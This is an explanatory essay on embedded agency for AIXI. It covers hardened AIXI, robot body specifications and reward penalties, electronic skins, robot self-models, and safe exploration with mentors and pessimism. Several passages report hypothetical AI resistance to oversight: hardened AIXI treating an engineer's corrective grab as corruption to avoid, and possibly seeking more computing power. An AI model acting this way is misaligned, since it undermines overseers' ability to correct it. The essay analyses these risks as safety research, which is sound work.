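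This gives AIXI a working notion of its body without anyone having to define it. The body consists of the places where a disturbance can make the action AIXI sees differ from the action it computes. For this robot, those places include the cabinet chip, its power supply, the motors and the network cable between them. Tyre tracks, which were awkward for the rough version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, don't count because scuffing them doesn't affect the turns that made them. A remote server counts if disturbing it changes what the robot does, so designers don't have to decide in advance whether to include it.

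This notion leaves out some things designers care about. A smashed camera, for example, ruins the robot's percepts without changing what its motors do, so AIXI has to learn the camera's value from the rewards it misses when the camera is broken. The boundary also depends on how designers let the agent observe its actions. A jammed elbow is action corruption if a camera shows the arm, but part of the world if the agent reads the current in the motors instead. Designers still make this choice, though it takes less knowledge of physics than deciding where every pain sensor should go.

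A person who overrides the robot also changes which movements follow from its choices. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt gave a general model of such cases for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their model specifies the probability $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that action $a$ occurs in state $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. This probability depends on the agent's whole policy and the current state, whereas Wyeth's $f$ depends on a single computed action and the history. *Discovering Agents* (2022) applies the model to an agent that a human can override, and concludes that the agent will generally get less reward if it ignores how the overrides work.

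Hardened AIXI takes interference with its actions into account, which may cause problems for engineers. It treats an engineer who grabs its arm to stop a dangerous movement as another source of corruption. If such corrections lower its reward, it has a reason to avoid them, just as it has a reason to avoid a furnace.

### Whether the agent would think its choices don't matter

The chip's physics determines what the robot does whether or not there is a magnet near the chip. AIXI might therefore conclude that its choices never have any effect. Paul Christiano argued along these lines that AIXI would explain its actions by the workings of the computer and then behave erratically, because its choices would have an effect only under far-fetched hypotheses.

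Wyeth replies that AIXI's programs receive the computed action as an input, so they don't have to predict it. When nobody is tampering, a very short program on which the robot does whatever AIXI computed predicts every turn correctly. A program that predicts the turns from the state of the chip has to forecast AIXI's choices, and no program in $\mathcal{M}$ can do that perfectly. If it gives each actual turn a probability of 95 per cent, it falls behind the short program by about 0.07 bits per turn, or 74 bits over 1,000 turns. When the magnet is near the cabinet chip, the short program fails and a physical explanation predicts better. AIXI will therefore tend to believe that its choices control the robot when they do.

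Wyeth also thinks some remaining doubt wouldn't matter. If AIXI's choices have no effect, every choice earns the same reward, so AIXI can decide by considering only the hypotheses in which its choices make a difference.

This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. Wyeth assumes that AIXI can tell when someone is tampering with it and use different methods of prediction at different times. More generally, he assumes that any theory people can easily describe, other than one that includes AIXI itself, starts with a reasonable weight, and that AIXI will adopt it if it predicts well. That is plausible for a rule about a magnet and a chip, but he doesn't prove that AIXI would learn such a rule in a realistic world.

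He suspects that people resemble hardened AIXI. We hear our own words and see our hands move, but these are percepts, and we may keep no separate record of the choices behind them. We may instead reconstruct those choices when we look back. He cites experiments in which psychologists could predict people's decisions before the people knew they had made them. He calls his argument far from rigorous.

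### What the tampering cannot teach

Until hardened AIXI has learned enough to protect itself, it still needs pain signals or watchful engineers, whom Wyeth compares to parents. He expects an embedded AIXI to need a handful of other tricks and insights in practice.

Hardened AIXI also has to remember its percepts correctly. If a magnet scrambles the stored camera frames, the agent reconstructs its choices from a false history and acts as AIXI would after a different history. To describe this interference exactly, $f$ would have to compute what AIXI would do after that other history, which no computable function can do. The equation in the theorem still holds, but the extended environment may fall outside $\mathcal{M}$, so AIXI is not guaranteed to learn it. AIXI might still learn a rough substitute, such as "my turns become random after this".

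Wyeth points out that the agent learns that it depends on hardware only through side effects on its performance. It may be unable to learn this just by observing that computers exist. If an identical robot's chip cracks, hardened AIXI may have no reason to protect its own chip until someone has tampered with it. Wyeth isn't certain that this limitation is real, and he can't think of a case where it would cause trouble in practice. He also says that the agent seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer, but he doesn't know whether that matters outside philosophy.

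### Foreseeing a better processor

The previous section's delivery robot had a poor chip that sent it the wrong way at one junction in five. If the chip garbles choices that AIXI has already computed correctly, hardened AIXI can see the errors, so it accepts the upgrade that unhardened AIXI rejected.

A slow processor is a harder case. A real machine only approximates AIXI, and the processor that made the bad choices also has to recompute them, so it may repeat its mistakes and find nothing wrong. If engineers install a faster processor, the agent might recheck its old percepts, find that it should have turned right at 200 junctions where it turned left, and treat those turns as corrupted actions. It might then conclude that computing power reduces corruption and try to get more of it.

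Wyeth has not been able to prove that an agent would seek more computing power in this way. An approximation may change its answers back and forth as it gets more time, so the agent could find mismatches that have little to do with how good its hardware is. An agent that did seek more computing power would also need at least one upgrade to learn from.

A commenter under the post thought an approximation of AIXI could fairly easily predict the effect of losing computing power, but doubted that it could foresee large gains. The commenter argued that the agent might extrapolate from how its performance had improved with computing power, but could not work out the benefit of making itself ten times smarter and having each smarter version do the same, several times over. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases, and called it an open question whether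 hardened AIXI would pursue more computing power. AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that Wyeth and colleagues announced in July 2026, still lists as an open question how best to model embedded agents reasoning about themselves as they improve.

### Radiation and deep water

In his 2025 post, Wyeth considers a game from Nate Soares's critique of AIXI in which a box of prizes destroys itself if it detects too much heat from the agent's thinking. Wyeth finds the example weak because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computing can learn that certain computations heat the box. He suggests a version in which the heat makes the agent's hardware misbehave, as the furnace did. Unhardened AIXI would not learn to predict this because, as he puts it, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

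Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler example, a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. Unhardened AIXI keeps going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Hardened AIXI can learn which rooms interfere with its actions and stay out of them.

Wyeth's later proposal, self-reflective AIXI, predicts actions and percepts together, like joint AIXI, and doesn't have to reconstruct its past choices. Unlike joint AIXI, it uses a reflective oracle and plans only one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does. If it has learned that it misbehaves after entering a radioactive room, it expects to do so again. It is worse than hardened AIXI at correcting for reversals. If something always swaps left and right, hardened AIXI computes "left" to get a right turn, while self-reflective AIXI picks "right" and turns left.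 Wyeth considers this fairly reasonable, because a decision theory is meant to identify the action the agent wants to take when it has control.

Self-reflective AIXI can also doubt itself too much. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher called Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but it could choose to sink after jumping in. If staying put is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0, an agent that predicts its own behaviour jumps only if it thinks it has more than a 50% chance of choosing to swim. If it doesn't jump, it never finds out that it would have swum. Hardened AIXI plans the whole crossing, so it jumps unless it has reason to expect interference in the water.

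Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off here, because an agent built to trust its own plans could not reason this way about what might corrupt its actions. He tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI acts almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing the same way, but he has since found a gap in the proof and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

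## Whether a body is costly to specify: how robots are built

Robot engineers usually decide what is part of a robot's body before the robot first moves. They list its parts in a file, load the file into a physics simulator, and use the names in the file to work out penalties. Wyeth argued that nobody has to make this decision if sensors supply the robot's pain signals.

### A file that lists the parts

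A common format for describing robots is the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF). *Understanding URDF* (2023) describes it as readable text that sets out a robot's structure, masses, appearance and collision shapes. Each rigid part is a link, and each joint connects a parent link to a child link. The smallest valid file contains the robot's name and one link. The paper's worked example, an arm that moves in a plane, has three links and two joints.

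Programs use the file to check whether a robot is about to hit itself. They read the angle of each joint, work outwards from the base to locate every link, and test pairs of collision shapes for overlap. A robot with 30 links and 29 joints has 435 pairs of links. The 29 pairs that share a joint always touch, so programs skip them, along with any pairs that can never meet. *Beyond URDF* (2025) proposes a successor format that stores the pairs to skip and the smallest, average and largest distances between links.

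A seven-joint arm gives a rough idea of how many bits such a description needs. Each joint's axis takes four numbers, two for its direction and two for its position, for a total of 28. If a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) represents each of the eight links, its end points and radius take seven numbers per link, or 56 in total. At 16 bits per number, the whole arm takes 1,344 bits, compared with about 16,000 for Hutter's lowest guess for the physics of our universe. Real files are longer because engineers write them as text and often add detailed surfaces, but they aren't hard to produce.

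Those 1,344 bits are useful only to a program that already models three-dimensional space and rigid objects. A URDF file gives each link's mass, but the simulator supplies gravity, friction and the rule that solid things don't pass through each other. The format also can't describe soft parts, so engineers must treat a rubber tyre as rigid or leave it out. The commenter under Wyeth's post was right that describing a body requires a physics, but engineers have already written one, and the same simulator works for every robot.

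The body is whatever the file lists, which also resolves several questions that looked awkward in the abstract. A link keeps its name when a mechanic replaces the motor inside it, and a wrench in the robot's hand is not part of the body unless someone adds a link for it.

*Extracting Semantics* (2026) points out that a minimal robot description file contains only names, joint types and structure, and that one camera may appear as several links, one for each lens. The paper proposes using a language model to group such links and classify them as a camera. Simulators don't need this grouping, but anyone who wants to protect "the camera" has to know which links belong to it. The file also doesn't define damage, which engineers usually specify in the reward.

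### What a walking robot loses reward for

In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a controller for the Unitree B1, a heavy four-legged robot, entirely in simulation. The controller sets the torque of twelve motors, and the reward has sixteen terms.

| What the term measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeping a regular gait | +10 |
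| Matching the commanded speed | +7 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | +5 |
| Time each foot spends in the air, less 0.3 seconds | +5 |
| Staying "alive" | +0.75 |
| Tilt of the trunk | −3 |
| Rolling and pitching of the trunk | −2 |
| Contact on a thigh | −1 |
| Differences in air time between feet | −1 |
| Joints away from the normal stance | −0.7 |
| Abrupt changes in the controller's output | −0.6 |
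| Feet slipping | −0.5 |
| Contact on a calf | −0.2 |
| Joint speed | −0.01 |
| Joint torque | −0.0005 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.000025 |

The terms use different units, so a larger weight doesn't always mean a larger effect. "Alive" means that the trunk, hips and thighs aren't touching anything. If each thigh in contact counts as 1, a robot that scrapes one thigh loses 1 for the contact and gives up the 0.75 for staying alive. The reward for speed is

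$$7\,e^{-|\Delta v|/0.25},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the error in metres per second. A robot walking at exactly the right speed would lose the same 1.75 by being 0.07 metres per second off. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had to choose this exchange rate, just as the delivery robot's designers had to choose how much pain should count against progress.

The torque penalty is weaker. Each motor can produce about 140 newton-metres, so if the term adds up the torques, the penalty is 0.84 per step when all twelve motors run at full torque and 0.07 when only one does. This discourages wasted effort but does little to protect a single motor that is about to burn out.

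None of these penalties needs a sensor on the thigh, because the simulator can detect the contact from the robot's description, which includes a part called the thigh and gives its shape. The controller receives readings of the robot's motion, joints, previous torques and foot contacts, along with the user's commands, but no readings of thigh contact. The penalties stop when training ends, and the robot keeps only the habits they produced. AIXI, by contrast, would receive rewards for as long as it ran, so its designers would need something in the real world to produce them.

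Designers often penalize a robot much more for a fall than for a scrape. Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *EFGCL*, trained an 18-kilogram four-legged robot to jump and do flips. At each step, the robot loses 1 point of reward for each of 14 non-foot parts that touches the ground. If the trunk touches the ground, the trial ends and the robot loses 100 points. The task terms of the reward add at most 3 points per step, so landing on the trunk cancels the reward from at least 33 perfect steps.

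Humanoid controllers have similar penalties. *CLOT* (2026), which trains a humanoid to copy a person's movements, uses a penalty weight of 30 for collisions and 200 for a trial that ends early. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a torque penalty of 0.002 with a termination penalty of 10 for contact on the arms, body or head.

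Which contacts are wrong depends on the task. *REACH* (2026) trains a humanoid to crawl through confined spaces and to change between standing and crawling. During training for these changes, a penalty of 0.3 applies to contact on any part except the ankles, wrists and knees. In the squatting phase, a further penalty of 0.5 applies to contact on any part except the feet. A knee on the floor therefore incurs no penalty at one moment and a penalty of 0.5 a little later. The designers can write each rule in one line because the simulator tracks the knee and how far the movement has gone.

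### Weighing a blow by where it lands

A robot that is certain to fall can still choose which part hits the ground. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to protect its expensive parts. They sorted its parts by replacement cost and by how much the robot needs them, then gave each part $i$ a weight $w_i$. The head and hands have a weight of 1,000, the shanks and shoulders 1, and the torso, thighs and elbows 0.5. Leaving out the overall scale, the contact penalty is

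$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,[f_i-m_ig]_+ \;+\; 0.3\,\max_i\, w_i\,[f_i-m_ig]_+,$$

where the sum and maximum cover the $N$ parts in contact, $f_i$ is the force on a part and $m_ig$ is the part's own weight. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The first term averages the blows, which rewards the robot for spreading an impact over several parts. The second adds a share of the worst one. A blow of 10 newtons to the head counts as much as one of 20,000 newtons to the torso.

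Meng and colleagues also had to correct for the body description. The collision shapes of neighbouring parts often overlap slightly in the simulator, even though the real parts fit together exactly. The simulator treats the overlap as a crash and computes enormous forces, so the robot would lose reward even when undamaged. The researchers therefore ignored contacts between neighbouring parts and instead penalised the load on each joint, using a threshold from the hardware specifications, and any outside torque beyond the motor's rated maximum.

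SafeFall was tested on more than 5,000 simulated falls. With a controller that kept trying to walk, the peak contact force averaged 4,036 newtons, and 99 per cent of falls brought contact on protected parts. Damping, a common fallback in which the motors simply resist movement, reduced these figures to 3,138 newtons and 56 per cent. SafeFall reduced them to 1,279 newtons and 0.7 per cent.

On the real robot, the peak impulse (force multiplied by time) was 22 per cent lower than with damping. This is much smaller than the headline 68 per cent cut in contact force, but close to the 18 per cent drop in impulse against damping in simulation, which used a slightly different measure. The real robot did not learn any of this from pain. Its controller receives only joint readings, its tilt and rotation, and its own recent commands, because the hardware lacks the force readings that are easy to get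 in a simulator.

*Robot Crash Course* (2025), by Strauch, Müller and colleagues at Disney Research, used much milder weights for a small two-legged robot: 4 for the head, 3 for the shoulders, 2 for the elbows, and 1 for the pelvis and legs. In earlier experiments, the head had suffered most of the damage, followed by the shoulders and elbows. The penalty multiplies the force by the weight and squares the result, so a blow to the head is penalized as much as one four times as hard to the pelvis. In SafeFall, a blow to the head is penalized as much as one 2,000 times as hard to the torso. The two robots differ, but no law of physics determines either ratio.

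Strauch and colleagues also showed that designers can add a part to a body's specification with little work. They split the pelvis into a main part and a battery pack, then gave the battery a weight of 5 and every other part a weight of 1. The median impact on the battery fell from 36 newtons to zero, and the 95th percentile fell from 3,322 to 811. But this also left the robot further from its intended landing pose, raising its average joint error from 0.32 to 0.42 radians. The team also repeatedly knocked a real robot over with a stick, and it remained fully functional.

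Some researchers doubt that robots should have any parts they can sacrifice. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a falling person protects the head and neck first and may sacrifice an arm, which can heal. A commercial robot with a broken wrist has to stop work and wait for repair, just as it would with a broken knee. On that argument, the weights should be closer together. The disagreement is about money and repairs, and designers have to settle it as their part of the specification.

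### A skin that pulls the arm away

Artificial skins come closer to the pain signals Wyeth had in mind, because they measure contact on the robot itself. City University of Hong Kong's *News and Events* (2025) announced an electronic skin from Yu Xinge's research team that detects pain and injury and triggers protective reflexes. Each sensor sends pulses like those of a nerve cell. According to TechSpot, the pulse rate mainly conveys how hard something is pressing, while other features identify the sensor and therefore the location. Pressure above a preset pain threshold triggers a movement without involving the robot's central controller. In a test, an arm covered with the skin recoiled from excessive pressure.

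The sensors also send regular pulses when nothing is touching them. If the pulses stop, the system marks that patch as damaged or disconnected. The system can therefore detect a cut in the skin even when the blade has destroyed the sensor there. The published descriptions of the test show that the reflex works, but don't report how often it fails or how much damage it prevents.

An earlier electronic skin from the University of Glasgow learns its response instead of using a preset threshold. *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* describes this learning as taking place in the skin's own hardware, so the skin can respond without exchanging messages with a central processor. The Glasgow team uses "pain" only as shorthand for learning from an outside stimulus.

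These skins support Wyeth in one respect. Engineers can stick a patch on an arm without describing the arm's shape, and the patch reacts to whatever presses on it. But for the arm to recoil from the pressure, someone has to connect each patch to the right motor and the right direction, so the wiring includes a little of the robot's layout. A reflex also differs from a lowered reward, because it moves the arm this time but gives a learning agent no reason to keep away next time unless engineers also use the signal to lower the agent's reward.

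### Robots that learn their own shape

Designers might not need to describe a robot's body if the robot could discover it. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out how its parts fitted together, though they still had to give it a list of the parts and a physics simulator. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for arrangements of the parts that would have tilted the same way in the simulator. It then chose its next movement to distinguish between the best candidates. Once it had a good model of its body, it used the model to find a way of walking. After the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a new gait.

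Later work disagrees about whether a damaged robot needs a model of itself. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), a robot that builds such a model can cope with very large changes. Methods that adjust the controller directly often rely on the damaged robot still behaving much like the undamaged one in simulation.

*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method for identifying which limbs a robot has lost. The robot tries to walk as it did before the damage, and the method infers the missing limbs from the readings of a single motion sensor unit. It worked on data from a damaged robot on slopes, sand and rocks. It avoids random test movements, which are common in such work but could damage the robot further. The designers still supplied the undamaged robot's gait and the list of quantities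 that damage could change.

The most detailed recent example concerns undamaged robots. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, had robots learn their appearance from images and their joint axes from the movements of the hand. To find an axis, they move one joint at a time. Write the position and orientation of the hand as

$$T(q)=A\,e^{\hat\eta q}\,B,$$

where $q$ is the angle of the joint, $e^{\hat\eta q}$ is the turn it makes, $A$ covers everything before the joint, and $B$ covers everything after it. Comparing two angles gives

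$$T(q_b)\,T(q_a)^{-1}=A\,e^{\hat\eta(q_b-q_a)}A^{-1}.$$

Because $B$ has cancelled out, the robot can find the axis without knowing the shape of the arm beyond the joint or exactly where someone fixed the marker on its hand.

This takes little data. Chen and Tan recorded between 6 and 25 hand positions per joint. On a real six-joint arm, they also used 202 images from one camera position to refine and test its appearance, and 20 arm positions to line up the model with the camera's measurements. The learned model predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, against 11.7 for the manufacturer's model after calibration. But when the arm had to reach targets without feedback, the manufacturer's model did slightly better on the 12 targets that both models could handle, with a median error of 4.8 millimetres against 6.0.

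The designers did not give the robot a URDF file, but they still supplied a good deal:

- calibrated cameras pointed at the robot, and readings of its joint angles
- the order in which the joints connect
- an outline in each image showing which pixels belonged to the robot
- outside measurements of the hand's position, which on the real arm came from a marker and a camera
- the assumption that the robot consists of rigid parts turning or sliding on fixed axes

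On a simulated seven-joint arm, an operator also had to describe one part so that software could mark it in the images. The part is a nearly uniform cylinder that turns about its own centre, so the images look almost the same whether it turns or stays still, and a person had to supply the missing information. The ring of eight cells raised the same difficulty.

A model can predict images well and still be wrong about the robot's body, even when every part visibly moves. Chen and Tan compared two models of the seven-joint arm that differed only in their joint axes, one set learned from images and the other from hand measurements. The models differed by about half a decibel on a standard measure of image quality, but the first misplaced the hand by 34.2 millimetres on average and the second by 2.5. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model scored better on the images.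 A universal agent that received only such images would have little evidence to separate the two models, but it would have plenty if its reward depended on the hand arriving in the right place.

Other self-models use less equipment but still depend on manual work or prior knowledge. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) notes that robots can also learn their shape from motion sensors, but someone has to attach many of these sensors to the links. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a robot with twelve joints that learned to predict its own movement from a single camera on its body, without knowing its shape beforehand. According to this review, that system and a related one both assume the robot already knows which body in view is its own.

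Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred or noisy images and busy backgrounds make a robot worse at estimating its own shape, planning and recovering from damage. They restored near-normal performance by cleaning up the images and adding software that separates the robot from its surroundings.

A robot can sometimes find its own body in an image without labels. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes work in which a humanoid picks itself out from several bodies by checking which one moves in response to its commands. Wyeth's hardened AIXI also compares the actions it computes with the movements it sees. The test takes little effort and needs no description of the robot, but it identifies what responds to commands, such as an arm, and may miss the hardware that computes them, such as a processor in a cabinet down the hall.

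### When nobody wrote the physics

In these robots, the body is easy to specify because people wrote the physics that gives the description its meaning. Engineers then use that description, rather than the sensors Wyeth expected, to compute the penalty for a scraped thigh or a blow to the head.

Engineers could use the same method with AIXI. Suppose a computer beside the robot reads its joint angles, uses a URDF file to work out where the arm is, and finds the nearest wall with a depth camera. When the arm comes within two centimetres of the wall, the computer lowers the reward. The designers have defined the arm exactly, but only in their own program. AIXI receives only a number, as it does with the thermometer wired to the reward. A definition is too hard to write only if it has to refer to something inside AIXI's own models, which the designers did not write and cannot easily read.

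That method works only for damage that the designers' physics covers. A rigid-body simulator can compute a blow to the head, but it doesn't model heat, electricity or memory errors. Designers could add the processor to the file as a small box, and the simulator would then detect an anvil landing on it. To penalise overheating, they would need a model of heat or a thermometer. To penalise a hairline crack that no instrument detects, they would have to find the crack in the agent's own model, if it is represented there at all.

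Learned world models for robots are partly like AIXI's. Designers don't write their internal variables by hand, and probes read some of them better than others. But designers don't yet depend on reading these variables to protect the robot. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) added a learned world model to a humanoid's controller and still trained the controller with a hand-written reward. That reward has terms for posture, energy and joint safety, and it penalizes putting a foot through the vertical face of a stair. The designers could write the stair penalty without knowing how the learned model represented the stairs, because they knew the stairs' shape in the simulator.

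This would change if a robot learned mainly from its own experience and judged its plans by its learned model's predictions. Designers would then have to read the model to guard against damage they couldn't measure. Such a robot would still be easier to inspect than AIXI, because engineers could examine its network and compare it with a simulator.

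## Whether the warning comes before the damage

Engineers can lower AIXI's reward when its arm comes within two centimetres of a wall because they know where the wall is and the arm can still stop. But in his dialogue on LessWrong, Bensinger objects that some dangers give no warning until it is too late, and he compares two robots near a cliff. The first is looking for a cure for cancer and has no work to do at the cliff, so its trainers can punish it for going anywhere near. The second rescues mountain climbers and has to work at the edge, so its trainers must teach it exactly which movements are safe there. Bensinger thinks learning from rewards is less reliable when a single act can cause instant death.

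### Working at the edge

Suppose the rescue robot tips over if it leans out by more than 20 degrees. It can reach most climbers by leaning 12 degrees, so its designers make the pain start at 15. Then a climber gets stuck on a lower ledge, and the robot has to lean 18 degrees to reach him. It saves him if the pain is mild, but leaves him there if the pain is severe. Either way, the robot doesn't learn from the signal that 18 degrees is safe and 21 would tip it over. Designers who know the limit can move the threshold to 19, but on loose gravel the robot might tip at 16, before it felt any pain.

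To help a robot avoid damage, a pain signal has to come while the robot can still save itself, which may be well before anything breaks. For example, a robot that tips over the edge of a 20-metre drop falls for about two seconds. If it acts ten times a second, a pain signal at the start of the fall comes about 20 actions before the damage, but none of those actions will help.

Engineers can put the robot on a safety rope and let it tip over a few times, so that it survives to use what it learns. But they must first have thought of cliffs, so Bensinger's complaint that trainers can punish only the hazards they foresee applies here too. Xia expected AIXI to predict a ninth deadly thing from eight others, but all eight caused pain as they drew near, so AIXI learns little from them about a hazard that looks harmless until the last step.

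### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Several people replied that this problem is not specific to AIXI. An anonymous AIXI specialist, responding to one of Bensinger's earlier essays, accepted that AIXI might drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is bad. The specialist said the same of any learner, including people, whether or not it knows its own algorithm.

V_V, the commenter who discussed belief in souls, made the same argument about learning by trial and error in non-ergodic environments. In an ergodic environment, an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. A world with cliffs is non-ergodic. V_V thought an agent generally needs prior knowledge to cope with such a world. People know without trying it that cutting off a finger would be bad, and V_V attributed this to innate knowledge. A robot that had to look after itself would need something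 equivalent.

Bensinger answered that no living person has experienced death, yet people predict and avoid it by generalising from what happens to others, and that evolved fears don't fully explain this. V_V replied that people also start with a concept of being dead and an assumption that it is bad, then use experience to work out what could kill them.

Both have a point, and which one matters depends on the hazard. If AIXI sees another robot go over a cliff and stop moving, it can predict that its own motors would stop too. It can do this without knowing that it is a machine, since motors are ordinary objects in its world model. The furnace that cracked the delivery robot's chip is different because it harmed the robot's later choices. For cliffs, V_V's diagnosis seems right, because an agent that goes over one has no chance to learn from the mistake.

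### Why trying everything ends in ruin

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a theorem that supports V_V. It concerns agents that eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the average future reward, between 0 and 1, that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, with later rewards discounted. Let $V^*_\nu$ be the best value any policy could achieve from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable $\nu$,

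$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\right]=0$$

with probability 1. This is a modest standard, because it judges the agent from wherever it has ended up. A wrecked robot at the bottom of a cliff meets it, since no policy could earn anything from there.

The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to approach the maximum reward for ever. It then states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible if no plan keeps the agent's chance of causing it above some fixed positive level. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, and they note that even a pen is enough to give a person the ability, as mental hospitals recognize.

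The proof uses a possibility much like Bensinger's heap of reward at the bottom of the cliff. Suppose the agent keeps getting chances to lean out by 25 degrees but stops after trying it ten times. Some computable environment matches the real one until the eleventh try, then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent can't rule this environment out from its evidence. If it never tries again, it falls short of the best possible value there, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep leaning out, however often it has gone badly. If each try has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $N$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. At 1 per cent per try, that falls below one half after 69 tries and below 1 per cent after 459.

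Pain signals can't save such an agent. They lower the reward near the edge, but the agent still has to test whether the next try leads to heaven. A better self-model wouldn't help either, because the theorem covers any agent that picks actions, observes the reward and can't rule out any computable environment in advance.

The theorem also doesn't require a definition of the body. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, since the result holds for any event, meaning any set of histories. They suggest it could even mean every history after which a particular person, asked whether the agent seemed destroyed, would probably say yes. But because events are sets of histories, the theorem doesn't cover a crack that never affects a percept.

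AIXI escapes because it isn't asymptotically optimal. It may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version that has two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it never pays. The agent gives "never" a probability of one half and "from the start" a probability of one quarter. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth

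$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

which beats the safe 0.5. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks to the first action for good. If the second would have started paying at step 1,000, the agent never finds out.

Pain works only on an agent that is willing to leave some possibilities untested. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test it, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question. The AIXI specialist called it a blessing that AIXI has no guarantee that holds in every environment, because this lets trainers steer AIXI away from dangerous experiments.

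### Letting a mentor take the risks

Cohen and colleagues also designed Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee estimates how much it would learn from handing over control for various lengths of time, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. Otherwise it picks the actions with the highest expected reward. If its hypotheses include the mentor's true policy and it doesn't plan further and further ahead as it ages, its chance of deferring falls to zero, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

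Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep learning a fixed amount from the mentor forever. Once it has little left to learn, it can accurately predict how much reward it would earn by acting as the mentor does. If its own behaviour earned less, it would notice and change.

A mentor who steers the robot can protect it from some hazards that neither of them has thought of. An experienced mountain rescuer may avoid a dangerous sequence of movements because nobody works that way, whereas a watcher with a punishment button has to recognise the danger. This partly answers Bensinger's worry about unforeseen hazards, but only while the rescuer is in control.

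Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells with walls, reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. Unlike a human rescuer, the mentor knew where every trap was. It avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

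Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the actions it chooses itself may not be. It could generalise badly and walk off a cliff while pursuing a reward it confidently predicts. The guarantee that it matches the mentor's performance would still hold, because a mentor who took over at the bottom of the cliff couldn't earn any reward either.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) addressed this problem with an agent that plans for the worst. It adds world models in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. A route along a narrow ledge is worth 0.9 under the first and nothing under the other two, while the ordinary path is worth 0.6 under all three.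 The ledge is worth 0.81 on average, so AIXI takes it. An agent with a 95 per cent threshold has to include the second model, so it values the ledge at zero and takes the path.

The AIXI specialist guessed that a pessimistic AIXI might be easy to control and still capable, though it would need "being pushed around a bit" to do anything. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pushed by a mentor, whom it consults when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case. They prove that, with enough pessimism and a suitable class of models, the agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before, even if the designers haven't specified that event. If the mentor has never let the robot fall, the robot probably won't fall through its own choice, even if nobody wired a sensor or defined a fall. But the calculation is intractable, and pessimism discourages the agent from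 trying new things, which a rescue robot may need to do when a climber is stuck somewhere new.

An agent with a mentor can't always learn to act safely on its own. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score an agent by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They show that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes can't happen. The agent can then ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

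Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that seek high reward in worlds with irreversible outcomes and infinitely many states. Their agent also transfers what it learns between similar states, so a mentor's handling of one icy ledge can guide it on the next. Its total shortfall in reward and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the time it has been running. However, a safe ledge and a deadly one may look alike to the robot.

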